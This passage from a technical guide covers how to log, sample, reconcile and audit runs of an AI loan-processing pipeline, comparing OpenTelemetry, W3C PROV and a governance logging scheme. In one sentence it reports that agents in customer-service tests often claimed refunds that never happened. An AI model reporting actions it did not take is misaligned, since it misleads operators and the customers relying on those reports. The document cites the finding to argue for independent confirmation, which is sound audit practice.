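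Head sampling doesn't bias the failure rate, so the lender could still estimate from 1,000 randomly chosen traces that about 6% of runs fail. But it would have lost the details of 540 failures, perhaps including every example of a rare type.

With tail sampling, the lender can keep every trace that contains an error and a small share of the rest. The sampler must hold each trace in memory until it decides whether to keep it. pkg.go.dev's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026), the documentation for an OpenTelemetry component, gives default settings of a 30-second wait and a limit of 50,000 traces. With these settings, the sampler can handle up to about 1,667 new traces per second. At 100 kilobytes per trace, a full buffer would need 5 gigabytes of memory. All spans of a trace must reach the same copy of the sampler, so a larger system needs extra machines to direct them there. OpenTelemetry notes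 that tail sampling can require dozens or hundreds of machines.

Even with all this memory, a tail sampler can lose failed runs.

| Situation | What the sampler does | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| More traces arrive than the buffer can hold | It removes the oldest, even if it has not yet made a decision | Enlarge the buffer |
| The error occurs after the wait is over | It applies the earlier decision to the late span, or treats the span as a new trace if that decision has left memory | Lengthen the wait and store past decisions for longer |
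| A trace exceeds an optional size limit | It drops the trace at once | Raise the limit or turn it off |
| The sampler shuts down | An optional setting makes it drop all pending traces | Leave the setting off, so that it decides on the partial data |
| A refusal arrives as a normal response | A rule that looks only for errors does not match it | Add the run's outcome to the trace and select on that |

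The size limit is a particular risk for agents, because an agent that repeats the same search until it gives up produces an unusually long trace. The wait matters more for the lender. If an application with handwritten documents takes ten minutes and fails in the ninth, the sampler made its decision more than eight minutes earlier. A ten-minute wait would fix this but reduce the number of new traces the default buffer can handle to 83 per second. No practical wait is long enough to catch an applicant who never sends a clearer photo, or a loan officer who overrides the recommendation three days later.

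The lender doesn't need a live sampler. OpenTelemetry suggests considering sampling at about 1,000 traces per second or more. It says sampling may be unsuitable for systems that produce tens of small traces per second or fewer, and for those where regulation forbids dropping data. The lender receives an application about every four minutes, so it can store every trace and choose which ones to keep once the outcomes are known.

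### Logs that expire and failures that staff delete

A trace is of little use if the system deletes it before anyone needs it. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes investigating employees' unapproved use of AI tools. New log entries begin replacing the oldest as soon as an incident occurs. Firewall records of connections to AI services, often the clearest evidence of what data left the company, are frequently gone before her team arrives.

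Wityak also reports that on numerous occasions organisations spent three days looking for logs, then said they could not find them or had never stored them. She gives no rates, and companies that call in outside investigators may have worse records than others. Still, her account shows that a company can be wrong about its own logs. To check for this, someone at the lender could pick a few old applications at random each month and try to retrieve their complete traces.

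The lender should keep traces for longer than it takes to discover errors. The longest silent failure in Wu's study went unnoticed for 60 days, and a 30-day limit would delete the earliest evidence of a failure that long. A complaint about a declined loan may arrive even later. When one does, the lender should suspend deletion of the traces from that run and similar ones. Legal retention rules also set minimum and maximum periods.

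Staff also delete failures without meaning to hide anything. An engineer who sees the same crash 300 times may clear the whole batch as noise, although in the lender's case those 300 crashes could be 30% of all applications with handwritten documents. Developers who train a new model on past runs may copy the successful ones into a training set and discard the rest. The lender should instead keep every run, add the reason to the run when an alert is closed, and make the training set a filtered copy of the full store.

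Researchers need failed runs to develop ways of diagnosing agents. In their survey, Wang and colleagues list public datasets that include TRAIL, a set of agent traces with the errors marked, and Who & When, whose labels identify the agent responsible for a failure and the step where that agent went wrong. They also warn against shortening long traces too early, because later analysis cannot recover a decisive part once it is removed.

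### Checking that no run is missing

Even with these precautions, the lender needs a way to notice losses it did not foresee. Accountants reconcile a ledger with a bank statement, and the lender can do the same with its runs. For applications received in a given period, the following must hold:

intake = completed + failed + still open

If the intake count exceeds the number of applications the log accounts for, the difference is a finding, because those applications entered the pipeline and left no record of what happened to them. The intake count must come from a source other than the pipeline's log, such as the database behind the application form. Otherwise, an application that disappears before its start record is written will be missing from both counts.

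Suppose the lender received 10,000 applications in a month and its log lists 9,400 completed, 520 failed and 50 still open. These add up to 9,970, so 30 are missing from the log. If the 50 open applications later lapse and the 30 missing ones turn out to be crashes, the number of failures is 600. Without comparing the log total with the number of applications received, the lender would have reported 570.

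The lender should run the check separately for each type of document. Thirty missing runs are 0.3% of all applications, but if all of them had handwritten documents, they would be 3% of that group. The lender should compare identifiers as well as totals, because if 30 runs vanish and the log counts 30 retries as new runs, the totals agree despite both faults. Open runs need an age limit because a lost run can otherwise be counted as open indefinitely.

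A company that samples its traces must also count those it dropped on purpose. The tail sampler's counters help explain any other missing traces. One counts traces the sampler removed before deciding whether to keep them, and OpenTelemetry also lists one for traces dropped because they were too large.

### Keeping all failures and a sample of successes

The reconciliation check cannot detect silent failures, because they count as completed. Someone has to review completed runs to find them, but no lender can reread 9,400 applications a month. Complete traces, with scanned documents and model outputs, also take up space and contain personal data. The lender can therefore keep the short start and end records for all 10,000 runs, but complete traces only for the 600 runs that did not complete and a random 10% of those that did. This gives 600 + 940 = 1,540 complete traces, or 15.4% of all runs.

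The lender kept every failure but only one success in ten, so it must count each sampled success ten times when it calculates rates. In general, a record's weight is 1 divided by the probability of keeping it. Suppose reviewers check the 940 completed runs and find 28 wrong decisions.

| | Traces kept | Weight | Runs represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 600 | 1 | 600 |
| Completed, correct decision | 912 | 10 | 9,120 |
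| Completed, wrong decision | 28 | 10 | 280 |
| Total | 1,540 | | 10,000 |

The weighted share of correct decisions is 91.2%, which matches the true figure in the earlier example. Without weights it would be 912 out of 1,540, or 59.2%, understating the pipeline's accuracy. The lender should record in each trace the probability with which it was kept, so that analysts can still weight it correctly if the sampling rate later changes from 10% to 5%.

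The 95% confidence interval for the estimate of 280 wrong decisions runs from roughly 180 to 380. That is precise enough to show that the lender has a problem, but it may not be precise enough to compare one month with the next.

The sample of completed runs must be random. Reviewing only suspicious cases, such as very low incomes, finds only the kinds of error that someone has thought to look for, and it gives no estimate of how many others there are. The lender can review suspicious cases as well, which would probably find more errors per hour, as long as it keeps them separate when it calculates weighted rates.

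A uniform 10% sample keeps few cases from small groups. Of the 700 completed applications with handwritten documents, the lender would keep about 70. At an error rate of 3%, there is a 12% chance that none of those 70 contains an error. The lender could instead keep all 700 and give each a weight of 1, which would raise the total to 2,170 traces.

### How many runs to check

If a fault affects a share p of completed runs, the chance that a randomly chosen run does not have it is 1 − p. The chance that none of n runs has it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

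1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a fault in 0.5% of runs, this gives a 39% chance of seeing at least one faulty run in 100 runs and a 95% chance in 598. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in 100 completed runs has therefore learned little about whether such a fault exists, and it would affect 47 of the lender's applicants every month.

| Share of runs with the fault | Chance of seeing it in 100 runs | Chance of seeing it in 940 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
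|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% | Almost 100% | 59 |
| 1% | 63% | 99.99% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 39% | 99.1% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 61% | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance is about 3 divided by p.

These figures hold only if reviewers recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they notice a misread digit only half the time, a fault in 0.5% of runs is as hard to find as one in 0.25%. The chance of catching it in 598 runs then falls from 95% to 78%, and the lender would need to review 1,197 runs to get back to 95%.

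The lender has to see a fault at least twice to suspect a systemic error rather than a one-off mistake. If a fault occurs in 0.5% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least twice is 80% with 598 runs and about 95% with 940. If it occurs in only 0.1% of runs, the lender, sampling 940 runs a month, would need more than three months for a 95% chance of seeing it even once, and by then it would have affected about 30 applicants.

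## What the record of each run must contain

When a reviewer finds a wrong decision among the sampled runs, the lender can work out what caused it only if the pipeline stored the right details at the time. The lender can derive its list of fields from what an investigator will want to know: what input the system received, which version of it ran, what each step returned, who approved that version and what happened afterwards.

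### From questions to fields

Run and step identifiers let an investigator find every relevant record, usually starting from an applicant's name or application number. If one pipeline starts another, such as a separate fraud check, the second run should also store the identifier of the first, its parent. Otherwise the lender has two records about the same applicant and no evidence that one run led to the other.

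The record needs separate fields for the input the applicant sent and the input the model received, because the two are rarely identical. Suppose an applicant uploads a sharp photo of a handwritten payslip, and the pipeline shrinks it from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000 before passing it to the model. The top stroke of a 7 may disappear. An investigator with only the original would see a clear 7 and blame the model, although the resizing step caused the error. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a checklist for heads of security, calls for logging the data that the user submitted to the model. A lender that logged only the original upload to meet this requirement would have no record of the resized copy.

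Logging software can itself make the record incomplete. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard for recording calls to language models, allows the software to filter or shorten the messages it stores. The record should note any such cut, because an investigator may otherwise conclude that the model never received a passage that is missing only from the log.

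For each call to a model or tool, the lender needs to record the request, the response, the times and the attempt number. For each check, it needs to record the measured value, the limit and the verdict. A verdict of "failed" does not show whether an applicant's payments came to 41% or 140% of income, and the lender may later change the limit.

The record should give the run's ending, chosen from the eight in the first section, and the reason for it. OpenTelemetry recommends that error identifiers have few possible values, which makes errors easy to group and count. The lender can likewise choose each reason from a short list of codes and put any details in a free-text note. TechTarget also suggests logging how the model made its decision. The lender can store the model's explanation, labelled as model output.

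When people can edit a model's output, the record must contain both the original output and the edited version. Ojewale and colleagues describe a second hypothetical case, in which a language model drafts visit summaries and follow-up plans for doctors, who can accept, edit or overwrite them. Months later, the patient safety office notices delays in following up abnormal test results, many of them after visits where the doctor had used a draft. Investigators would need to know how often doctors accepted drafts with minimal edits. If the hospital had kept only the final notes, investigators could not tell whether the draft had omitted a follow-up or the doctor had deleted it.

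The record of the action taken should come from the system that carried it out. In Advani's customer-service tests, agents often reported refunds that had never happened, so the lender should rely on a confirmation from its payment system rather than the model's closing message.

The true outcome arrives last, sometimes years later, and the lender adds it as a new record with the original run's identifier. The lender should also record where the outcome came from, because the source determines what the outcome can verify. An employer's letter can confirm that the pipeline read the income correctly, but twelve punctual repayments cannot, since a borrower may repay a loan approved on the wrong figures.

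### Configuration versions

A configuration version identifies everything that shapes the pipeline's behaviour at a given time: the model, prompt, settings, tools, data sources and checks. The lender can write these into one file, store it permanently and include its identifier in the record of each run. If the file takes up 50 kilobytes, storing it once per version uses only that much space, whereas copying it into the records of 10,000 runs each month would use 500 megabytes.

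The record of each run must include its configuration version, because organisations often run two versions side by side and the date alone can't show which one was used. In the mortgage case that Ojewale and colleagues describe, the bank first gives its assistant to only some of its customers. Suppose the lender tries a new prompt on 1,000 of a month's 10,000 applications and gets 40 incomes wrong (4%), while the old prompt produces 45 wrong incomes in the other 9,000 (0.5%). Without the configuration version, the lender would see only that its overall error rate had risen to 0.85%, and might well attribute the rise to chance or messier payslips.

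The version file cannot fully describe a model that another company hosts, because a developer may request the model by a general name and leave the provider to choose the release. OpenTelemetry therefore has separate fields for the requested model (for example, "gpt-4") and the model that responded (for example, "gpt-4-0613"). The lender should put the requested model's name in the configuration file and the responding model's name in the record of each call. If the responding model's name changes while the configuration version stays the same, the provider has switched releases.

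Even the recorded provider name can be wrong. Several companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so logging software may label a call "openai" when another company's model answered it. OpenTelemetry suggests that the model names and server address may help identify the system actually used.

Ojewale and colleagues want enough detail to show when a change in configuration could plausibly explain a change in results. They do not think this requires an organisation to keep every low-level setting. But it is hard to know in advance which settings will matter, and most are short, so the lender loses little by recording them all.

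### Approvals, waivers and attestations

The scheme that Ojewale and colleagues propose records both what changed and who allowed the change, whereas a configuration file shows only what changed. Every event has the same core fields: an event identifier, the time, the system, the actor, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, and a "details" field for everything else. Two more fields link each event to the one before it, so that later changes to the log leave evidence. Events can also include a digital signature.

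| Group | Events in the scheme | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Start of fine-tuning, end of a training pass, evaluation, saved checkpoint, registered model file | The extraction model reads 98% of test payslips correctly |
| Deployment | Start and completion of deployment, change in who receives it, change in live configuration | The new prompt goes live for 10% of applications |
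| Operation | Data about each request and response, triggered safeguard, detected drift, incident opened or resolved | An officer reports a series of misread payslips |
| Governance | Approval, risk waiver, attestation | The head of credit risk approves the new prompt |

An approval authorises an action, such as using a dataset, deploying a model version or widening a rollout. A risk waiver permits a departure from a standard control for a limited time or purpose. For example, the lender might let a prompt go live before anyone has tested it on handwritten payslips, provided the test takes place by the end of March. In an attestation, someone vouches that a statement is true, for instance that the evaluation is complete or that a licence covers the intended use.

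The record of each of these decisions includes the person responsible, their reasons, the model or deployment it applies to, any conditions, and links to supporting documents, such as a risk assessment. If misread payslips later lead to wrong declines, an investigator can see whether the lender overlooked the risk or knowingly accepted it.

Industries can add their own rules to the core fields. For example, the paper describes a high-risk profile that requires an approval before any deployment is complete. A simple program could then search the record for deployments without an approval.

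So far the scheme exists as a prototype, an open-source Python library by Ojewale and colleagues that covers a representative part of it. The library records training events and web requests automatically, and a command-line tool lets managers enter approvals, waivers and attestations. The researchers sketch how investigators could use such records in their two hypothetical cases. They report no test in a real investigation, and they call for studies of how auditors and regulators actually use the data.

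The scheme also doesn't fully meet the lender's needs. Its core fields identify a model and a deployment but not a run, so the lender would have to put the run identifier under "details". For live requests, the prototype stores a hash (a short code calculated from the content that changes if the content does) and an optional short preview. The lender can use the hash to confirm that a payslip on file is the one the model received, but not to recover a lost payslip. The full design allows the record to point to more detailed internal logs, and the lender would need those logs to find a misread digit.

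### A failed run in full

The record below describes a run that ended in a human override. The applicant earns 2,700 a month and pays 300 a month on existing debts. The new loan would add 600 a month, and the lender caps total debt payments at 40% of income. For each field, the last column gives the question the lender could not answer without it.

| Field | Value in this run | Question without an answer if the field is missing |
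|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | R-48213 | Which stored steps and later outcomes belong to this run? |
| Earlier run | R-48102, which crashed on the same documents | Is this a new application or a second attempt? |
| Start and end | 3 March, 10:02, to 6 March, 09:15 | How long did the applicant wait? |
| Input as received | Photo of a handwritten payslip, 4,000 pixels wide | What did the applicant send? |
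| Input as passed to the model | The same photo at 1,000 pixels, with the full prompt | Was the 7 still legible when the model received it? |
| Configuration version | C-118 | Do other runs with the same set-up have the same error? |
| Approval of C-118 | Head of credit risk, 20 February, with a waiver of the handwriting test until 31 March | Who accepted the risk of misread handwriting? |
| Extraction call | Requested and responding model; monthly income 2,100; normal end | At which step did the wrong figure appear? |
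| Credit lookup | Attempt 1: timeout after 10 seconds. Attempt 2: debts of 300 a month | Did the credit service supply the debt figure? |
| Assessment call | Requested and responding model; recommendation to decline | What did the pipeline recommend before the officer stepped in? |
| Check result | Payments of 900 are 42.9% of income, above the 40% limit | By how much did the applicant miss the limit that day? |
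| How and why the run ended | Human override, reason code "misread document" | Did the officer correct an error or make an exception? |
| Human edit | Officer 31 changed the income from 2,100 to 2,700 on 5 March | Who changed which figure? |
| Action taken | The payment system confirms that it paid out the loan on 6 March | Did the applicant receive the money? |
| True outcome, added on 12 March | The employer confirms a monthly income of 2,700 | Was the officer right? |

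Some of these losses would be easier to repair than others. If the check result were missing, the lender could recalculate it from the income, the payments and the version of the rule. The lender could not recalculate the 2,100, because it came only from the model and a second reading of the payslip may differ. If both the extraction output and the officer's edit were missing, the record would show a recommended decline, an approval and a payslip that clearly reads 2,700, but not why the pipeline recommended the decline.

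Routing decisions need additional fields, such as the reason why the pipeline sent this file to an officer.

### W3C PROV and OpenTelemetry

The lender can base some of these fields on *PROV-DM* (2013), a general model from W3C, the web standards organisation, for describing where data came from. The model has three main concepts. An entity is a thing, such as the payslip photo. An activity is something that happens over time, such as the extraction. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

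In these terms, the extraction used the photo and generated an income figure. The model was the agent associated with the extraction, and it acted on behalf of the lender, which retains some responsibility for the result. The prompt can count as a plan, the steps an agent intends to follow. The officer's 2,700 is a revision of the model's 2,100, and both figures remain in the record.

W3C distinguishes using something from deriving a result from it. A painter who mixes a paint but never applies it to the canvas has used the paint, but the painting does not derive from it. Similarly, the lender's trace may record that credit data was used in a run, but the decision may not have derived from that data.

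PROV is weaker at recording failure. Start and end times are optional, and it has no standard attribute for whether an activity succeeded. If the extraction crashed, the record would show an activity that used a photo and generated nothing, just as it would if the extraction had worked and nobody had recorded the result. The lender can add its own attribute for success or failure, but other organisations' software would not be able to interpret it.

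OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI describe individual calls in more detail. For a model call, they require the operation type and the provider, plus the error type if the call failed. They recommend recording the model that responded, the temperature, the reason the model stopped and the number of tokens. The text of instructions, inputs and outputs is optional, as are the arguments and results of tool calls.

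By default, software that follows the conventions leaves all this text out. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that the software records only metadata, such as model names, token counts and durations, because the content can be sensitive. A lender that used this software with its default settings might know that the extraction took two seconds and ended normally, but would not know that the model returned 2,100.

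OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has fields for an agent's version, a prompt's name, and an evaluator's score and explanation, which could hold the result of a check. It has no dedicated field for a prompt's version, an approval, a human override, the action taken or the later outcome.

| What the lender needs | Ojewale and colleagues | W3C PROV | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between the steps of a run | No core field | Yes, through use and generation | Yes, through trace and parent identifiers |
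| Text of inputs and outputs | Hashes and summaries, with pointers to fuller logs | Identifiers, with optional attributes | Optional, off by default |
| Configuration version | Yes, through deployment events | Possible, as a plan | Model and settings, but no prompt version |
| How a run ended | No core field | No standard attribute | Error type and stop reason for each call |
| Approvals and waivers | Yes | Responsibility, but no approval type | No |
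| Human edits | No dedicated event | Yes, as revisions | No |
| Later outcome | Incidents only | No dedicated field | No dedicated field |

The conventions are also still changing. In June 2026, OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that, as of 21 August, they still had the status "Development" and the repository had no official release. *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability*, by the consultancy Rubinlake, rates them "Trial" because it considers that OpenTelemetry is the right way to connect different tools but that the AI conventions are not yet stable.

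Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI fields in every release of the conventions from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.37 replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". If the lender upgraded its software in June and later searched a year of records by the old name, it would find only those from before the upgrade, and no error would show that half were missing. The lender should therefore store the version of the conventions with each record and translate old names before it compares periods.

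In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang and colleagues list a unified trace format among the field's open problems. Until one exists, the lender can use OpenTelemetry's fields for individual calls, governance events like those of Ojewale and colleagues for approvals, and its own fields for overrides, actions and outcomes. The run identifier and the configuration version connect these three kinds of record.

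### Replay and reconstruction

An investigator can find out what happened in a run by reading the stored record (reconstruction) or by running the steps again (replay). With replay, the investigator can also learn things that are not in the record, such as what the pipeline would have decided with the correct income. But replay works only for steps that the lender can still repeat under the same conditions.

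| Step | Can the lender rerun it later? | What it must have stored |
|---|---|---|
| Affordability rule | Yes | The rule's version and the figures it used |
| Model on the lender's own machines | Yes, with routines that fix the order of the arithmetic | The exact input, model files, software and settings |
| Hosted model | Only while the provider offers that release, and the answer may differ | The exact input and output |
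| Credit lookup | No, because the applicant's debts change | The full response |
| Web page, such as an employer's site | No, because the page may change | A copy of the page |
| Officer's review | No | The edit, the reason and the papers the officer saw |

The record should contain a copy of any web page the run used, not just its address, because the content at an address can change. W3C gives the example of the BBC's news home page, which featured a certain item on 3 April 2012 but not the next day. PROV can treat the two days' pages as separate entities, although they share an address. If the lender's model had used a page from an employer's website in March, an investigator who opened the same address in June might find different content.

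Some providers of hosted models accept a seed, a number that influences the model's random choices. According to OpenTelemetry, reusing a seed only makes the same result "more likely", so the lender still has to store the output. It should also record the seed, since doing so takes little effort.

The most useful replay is often a partial one, in which the lender reruns one step and supplies the stored responses for all the others. In the sample run, the lender can replace the income of 2,100 with 2,700 and apply the affordability rule again. Payments of 900 are then 33.3% of income, so the application passes. This shows that the misread digit alone caused the applicant to exceed the limit.

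To find out whether the model would have recommended approval with the correct income, the lender has to call the assessment model again with that figure, several times because its answers vary. If the model recommended approval in 19 of 20 calls with the correct income of 2,700 and in none of 20 with the wrong income of 2,100, the error would be a convincing explanation for the decline. If it recommended a decline about as often with either figure, the investigator would have to look for another cause.

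Partial replay is harder with agents. An agent given a different income figure may look up something it didn't look up in the original run, and there is no stored response for that call. The investigator then has to stop the replay there or let the agent query today's data, which makes the result less certain. The lender must also disconnect every step with real-world effects before any replay, or the replay could pay out a second loan.

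### The objection from cost and clutter

Recording this much adds delay and storage costs, and a large store can make the important records harder to find. Ojewale and colleagues describe their library's overhead as modest but report no measurement. OpenTelemetry cites high storage costs as a reason for leaving out content by default, also without figures. The lender could measure the delay by processing the same 100 test applications with and without logging.

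The lender can estimate the storage it needs from the size and number of its runs. Suppose each run has 2 kilobytes of short fields, 100 kilobytes of text from all its model and tool calls, and 5 megabytes of scanned documents. At 10,000 runs a month, that is 20 megabytes of short fields, 1 gigabyte of text and 50 gigabytes of scans. The scans make up 98% of the total, and the lender probably already keeps them in the loan file. The run record can refer to that file instead of storing copies, provided the lender does not delete the file before the record.

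At this scale, the lender would save only 1 gigabyte a month by dropping the text, and it would lose the prompts and responses that show where an error began. A service with 10 million runs a month would produce a terabyte of text, so it has more reason to keep the text only for failed runs and a random sample of the rest. It could still keep the short fields for every run, which would take up 20 gigabytes a month.

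The lender can also avoid storing anything that fixed code can recreate. It doesn't need the resized photo if it has the original and the version of the program that resized it, although it should first check that the program produces an identical copy. OpenTelemetry recommends against recording tool definitions with every call because they can be large. The lender should instead store them in the configuration file, once per version.

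Clutter is a more serious concern for large systems. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that continuous use can generate millions of records, and that organisations need tools to summarise them and find anomalies. Both tasks are much easier when fields have fixed values than when they contain free text. An investigator can search for all runs under C-118 that ended in an override because of a misread document, and open only those traces. With free text, the investigator would have to guess every phrase an officer might have used.

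Sources disagree about logging raw text. Metadata would not show that the model read a 7 as a 1, but payslips are full of personal and sensitive content, which Ojewale and colleagues advise organisations to keep to a minimum by preferring metadata. OpenTelemetry's recommendation for live systems with sensitive data or large volumes is a reasonable compromise. The lender would keep the text in a separate store with stricter access and put only a reference to it in the trace.

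OpenTelemetry has not yet defined a common format for the reference from a trace to its separately stored text. Its conventions also call for uploading the text even if the sampler drops the trace, so the separate store can contain text that no trace refers to. The lender should therefore save the run identifier with both the text and the trace, so that an investigator can find each from the other.

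## Recording routing decisions

The record of run R-48213 shows that a loan officer corrected the applicant's income, but not why the pipeline sent the file to an officer. The pipeline had also selected the model that assessed the file earlier in the run. Each routing decision affects which errors can happen next, and some determine which outcomes the lender will ever see.

### What to store at each branch

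The same run passed through at least two branches, and each needs the same seven fields.

| Field | Choice of assessment model | Choice after the affordability check |
|---|---|---|
| Options available | Small model, large model | Decline, pass to an officer (the failed check rules out approval) |
| Scores | Predicted accuracy 0.80 and 0.96; predicted cost 0.2 and 2 cents | Payments exceed the limit by 2.9 points |
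| Rule or threshold in force | Subtract 0.05 from the accuracy for each cent of cost and take the higher result, but send a random tenth of files to the other model | Pass to an officer if the excess is under 5 points |
| Option chosen | Large model | Officer |
| Reason code | "Higher score" | "Near limit" |
| Probability of that choice | 0.9 | 1 |
| Kind of decision | First choice | Handover to a person |

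The last field can also read "retry" or "fallback".

The lender should record the cost penalty along with the scores, because the scores alone do not explain a choice. Its router subtracts this penalty from each model's predicted accuracy, a common rule that Wang, White and colleagues (2026) describe in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*. With a penalty of 0.05 for each cent of cost, the small model scores 0.79 and the large one 0.86, so the file goes to the large model. Doubling the penalty changes the scores to 0.78 and 0.76, and the same file goes to the small model. The lender should also store accuracy and cost separately. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, notes that a blended score cannot distinguish a costly but safe misrouting from a cheap but wrong one.

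Other routers apply a budget first. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) describes one that removes every model whose predicted cost exceeds the budget, then picks the highest-ranked model left. If the budget fell below the large model's predicted cost, that model would disappear from the options while its score stayed the same. Without the list of options, an investigator could not tell whether the large model had been too expensive, out of service or ranked lower.

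Routers also differ in what information they use. According to *LLMRouter* (2026), a software toolkit with 17 built-in routers, some ignore the query, while others use earlier calls in the same run or a user's history. If the lender's router uses past applications, two identical payslips can take different routes, so the record needs to include the history as it stood that day.

When an agent picks its next tool, there may be no score, and the probability of its choice is usually unknown. The lender should record that probability as unknown rather than as 1, which would mean that the agent could not have chosen otherwise.

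### Fallbacks that nobody recorded

If the large model is overloaded and the request times out, the pipeline, or a software library between it and the provider, may send the file to the small model instead. The run finishes normally, and if the log contains only the model chosen first, the small model's output will be attributed to the large one.

Suppose the large model gets 6% of difficult files wrong and the small model 30%. In one month the router assigns 1,000 difficult files to the large model, but 200 of them fall back to the small one. The large model makes 48 errors and the small model 60, so a log that records only the assigned model shows a 10.8% error rate for the large model. If 400 files fall back the next month, that rate rises to 15.6%. The lender might conclude that the large model has got worse and spend weeks rewriting its prompt, although neither model has changed. The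 remedy would be more capacity for the large model, or a rule that difficult files wait for it.

The responding model's name in each call record shows that a switch happened but not why. Some fallbacks don't involve a second model, for example when the credit service is down and the pipeline uses last month's debt figure. The lender therefore needs a fallback record that identifies the failed attempt, the substitute and the reason.

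Even with that record, the lender should compare the two error rates carefully. Timeouts may be most common with the longest documents, so the 200 files that fell back could be harder than the 800 that did not.

### Outcomes that a refusal hides

Even a complete routing record doesn't show what would have happened if a case had taken a different route. Suppose the lender approves 6,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 300 of them default while the other 5,700 repay. The lender can't tell how many of the 4,000 applicants it declined would have repaid, so the share of good borrowers among all applicants could be anywhere from 57% to 97%.

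The lender can still find some wrongful refusals by rereading payslips, because an applicant's income does not depend on the decision. If every figure was correct but the rule was too strict, the lender cannot tell which refusals were wrong, because refused applicants have no repayment record for the loan.

Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases that defendant, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) adds that unrecorded factors may influence both the decision and the outcome. For example, a judge may base the decision on something seen in the courtroom that also predicts whether the defendant will return. Ignoring such factors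 makes evaluations of an algorithm misleading.

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose loan officers A and B each receive 1,000 files. A approves 900. B approves 700, of whom 70 default. To test a scoring model, the lender takes A's 900 approved applicants and removes the 200 with the highest risk scores from the model. If 40 of the remaining 700 defaulted, the model did better than B at the same approval rate, and the comparison uses only observed outcomes.

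The comparison is fair only if A and B received similar files. The routing record can show whether the pipeline assigned files at random or sent the difficult ones to B. Contraction also provides no information about the 100 applicants whom even A refused.

The difficulty extends well beyond bail and credit. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process it would improve. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that if the decision-maker saw information missing from the record, some measures can only be narrowed to a range. Getting a single figure requires assuming that the recorded information accounts for the selection and that every kind of case had some chance of being selected.

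### Reject inference and its limits

Lenders have long tried to fill in the missing outcomes for applicants they refused, a practice called reject inference. The crudest method assumes every refused applicant would have defaulted. Another trains a model on accepted applicants and uses its predictions as outcomes for the refused. A third, parcelling, sorts refused applicants into bands by predicted risk and assumes a default rate for each band, usually higher than the rate among accepted applicants with the same score.

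These methods are hard to check because the true outcomes are missing by definition. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses rare data that make a check possible. Monedo, an online lender, had approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random, including to people it would normally have refused. Borrowers fell at least three consecutive months behind on 66% of these loans, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans approved in the ordinary way.

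The contrast is large, but the two groups cannot come from the same mix of applicants. Even if all 18,047 refused applicants in the data had defaulted, the overall default rate would be only 58%. The data may include only some of Monedo's refusals, or the random loans may come from a riskier period.

Kozodoi and colleagues trained scoring models with nine correction methods and tested them on the random loans. They measured the share of bad loans among the applicants each model ranked safest, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

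| Training method | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|
| Ignore refused applicants | 23.9% |
| Treat all refused applicants as defaulters | 31.4% |
| Parcelling | 24.0% |
| Give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the whole population | 23.5% |
| The team's own method, which labels only selected refusals | 22.1% |

Across four measures, only four of the nine methods did better on average than ignoring the refused applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues' own method did best, but they conclude that reject inference has modest potential to improve a scoring model.

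They had more success in predicting how well a model would perform. Estimates based on accepted applicants alone were off from the true share of bad loans by 3.6 percentage points. A method that repeatedly fills in the missing outcomes, using a prior estimate of each refused applicant's risk, was off by 1.3 points, but its result depends on the quality of that prior estimate.

Reject inference also depends on old records. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes that to correct for selection, a lender needs the applicant characteristics used in its current scoring model. A lender that deletes the files of refused applicants, or keeps only the final score, cannot make this correction. Kozodoi and colleagues add that a lender whose scoring models have changed over time can still assume that recorded information explains the selection, provided it has documented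 every change and knows the approval policy completely.

### Weighting each case by its probability

Where the pipeline makes some choices at random, the lender can correct for selection with the probabilities it stored. The method, inverse propensity weighting, uses the same principle as the earlier weighting of sampled traces. To estimate how often a branch would err on all n cases, add up over the cases that took it:

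estimated error rate = (1/n) × Σ Eᵢ / pᵢ

Here Eᵢ is 1 if the branch erred on case i and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the router's probability of sending that case down the branch. A case with pᵢ = 0.1 therefore counts ten times.

Suppose the lender has 500 easy files and 500 hard ones. Its router sends easy files to the small model with probability 0.9 and hard files with probability 0.1. The small model errs on 2% of the easy files and 30% of the hard ones.

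| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Files sent to the small model | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Errors in the log | 9 | 15 | 24 (4.8% of 500) |
| Weight of each error | 1/0.9 | 1/0.1 | |
| Weighted errors | 10 | 150 | 160 (16% of 1,000) |

The raw log shows a 4.8% error rate for the small model, but it would get 16% wrong if it handled every file. The large model receives the other 50 easy files and 450 hard ones. If it gets 2% of the easy files and 6% of the hard ones wrong, the log shows 28 errors in 500, or 5.6%, which makes it look worse than the small model. When the results are weighted to represent all the files, its error rate is 4%, a quarter of the small model's. A lender that relied on the raw log might drop the better model because it had received more of the hard files.

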